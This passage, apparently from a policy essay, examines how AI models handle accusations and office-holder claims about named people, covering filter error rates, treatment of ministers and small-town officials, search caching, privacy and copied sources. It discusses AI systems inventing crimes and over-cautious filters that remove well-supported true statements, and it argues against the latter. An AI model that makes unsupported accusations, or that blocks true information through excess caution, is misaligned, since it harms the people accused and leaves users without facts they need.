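A stronger objection is that checking can be over-cautious. Suppose a program reviews 10,000 accusations in draft answers, of which 2% are unsupported. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly removes 5% of the well-supported ones, it removes 180 unsupported accusations and 490 well-supported ones. That is worthwhile only if letting through one unsupported accusation does more harm than losing about 2.7 well-supported ones. Many people would accept that ratio for invented crimes. But if a better model makes unsupported accusations only 0.5% of the time, the same program removes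 45 unsupported accusations and about 498 well-supported ones, and the ratio rises to about 11.

A filter that was sensible for an old model can do more harm than good when the same filter is used with a new one. Developers should measure how often a check removes true statements and adjust it for each model. Losing these statements matters because a tenant may need to know that a landlord has been convicted of fraud, and voters need to know if a minister has been.

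### Protection for the powerful

A rule against unsupported accusations could become an excuse not to discuss corruption, especially when a minister complains. The 2025 Spec treats refusing to discuss a polarizing subject as a form of bias, because refusal favours the accepted account.

The policy reduces this risk by restricting claims about prominent people the least. An assistant that finds a reliable report of a minister's conviction should state it plainly. It can also report a newspaper's well-sourced allegation, attributing it and including the denial. Criticism of a minister's decisions needs no court record because it doesn't accuse anyone of a crime. A complaint leads to a check of the claim, so true claims stay. Name filters, by contrast, remove everything about anyone on the list.

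The objection still holds in places without a free press. If a government controls the newspapers, the evidence against a minister may exist only in videos, leaked documents or exiled journalists' posts. A system that relies only on established outlets would omit whatever the government keeps out of them. The assistant can open such material, describe what it shows and explain who published it, but it often can't confirm the accusation, so some true accusations will get weaker treatment than they deserve. This drawback seems worth accepting, because relaxing the rule would also let governments spread false accusations against the exiles.

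The policy is also weak on small-town officials. Tarrick held public power, so residents of Dunmere had good reason to ask about his conduct in office. But the only newspaper that might have investigated him may have closed years ago. The policy should treat him as a public figure for his official acts and as a private person for his family life, including the illness of the parent he resigned to care for.

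### The price of searching

Searching before every status claim costs money and slows answers. A developer can reduce the number of searches by reusing results across users. Suppose people ask a million questions a day about the holders of 5,000 offices. If the system checks each office once an hour and records the result and the time of the check, it makes 120,000 checks a day instead of a million. It can also skip the search when new events can't change the answer, as with a question about who was mayor in 2022.

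Storing search results helps much less with obscure people, because users rarely ask about the same one. An hour is also too long to wait for an update after a coup or a reported death, so those questions need a fresh search every time. A developer with a limited budget should spend it first on searches about deaths, accusations and offices in the news, and use dated answers for the rest.

Searching can also reduce people's privacy. A search for a private woman's name sends it to another company, possibly alongside a word such as "fraud". The policy avoids this for most questions about little-known people by not searching. When it does search, users who wanted an instant answer will notice the delay. A free offline assistant on a phone can't follow the full policy and will have to decline more questions.

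### Weak pages behind a citation

A link makes an answer look well supported even when the linked page is poor. In the Munich case, Google's Overviews cited a law firm's real warning about a different business. Requiring the system to open the page and match the exact charge to the exact person would have stopped that error. It would also stop an assistant from attributing a fraud finding to a court when only a regulator had alleged fraud.

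These rules would not stop an assistant from repeating an error in its source. Early press reports in 2009 wrongly said that Senator Robert Byrd had fallen ill, and an assistant that followed every rule might have repeated them. A second source helps only if it is independent. If two newspapers each have a 2% chance of making a particular error and they work separately, the chance that both make it is 0.04%. If one copied the other, the chance is still 2%, even though the reader sees two citations.

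Copying is harder to detect now that models help to write the pages that other models read. KIberblick's article on the new Spec ends with a note that AI helped to write or edit it and that editors checked it, which is a more candid disclosure than many sites give. An invented charge against Tarrick could pass from an assistant into an unlabelled article and then become a source for another assistant's answer. Copied articles often add no named reporter, court file number or quotation of their own, so a system can look for these, but they aren't proof because a model can invent them too. For a serious accusation against a private person, the system should trace the story to a court, an official body or a newsroom that did its own reporting, and leave the accusation out if it can't.
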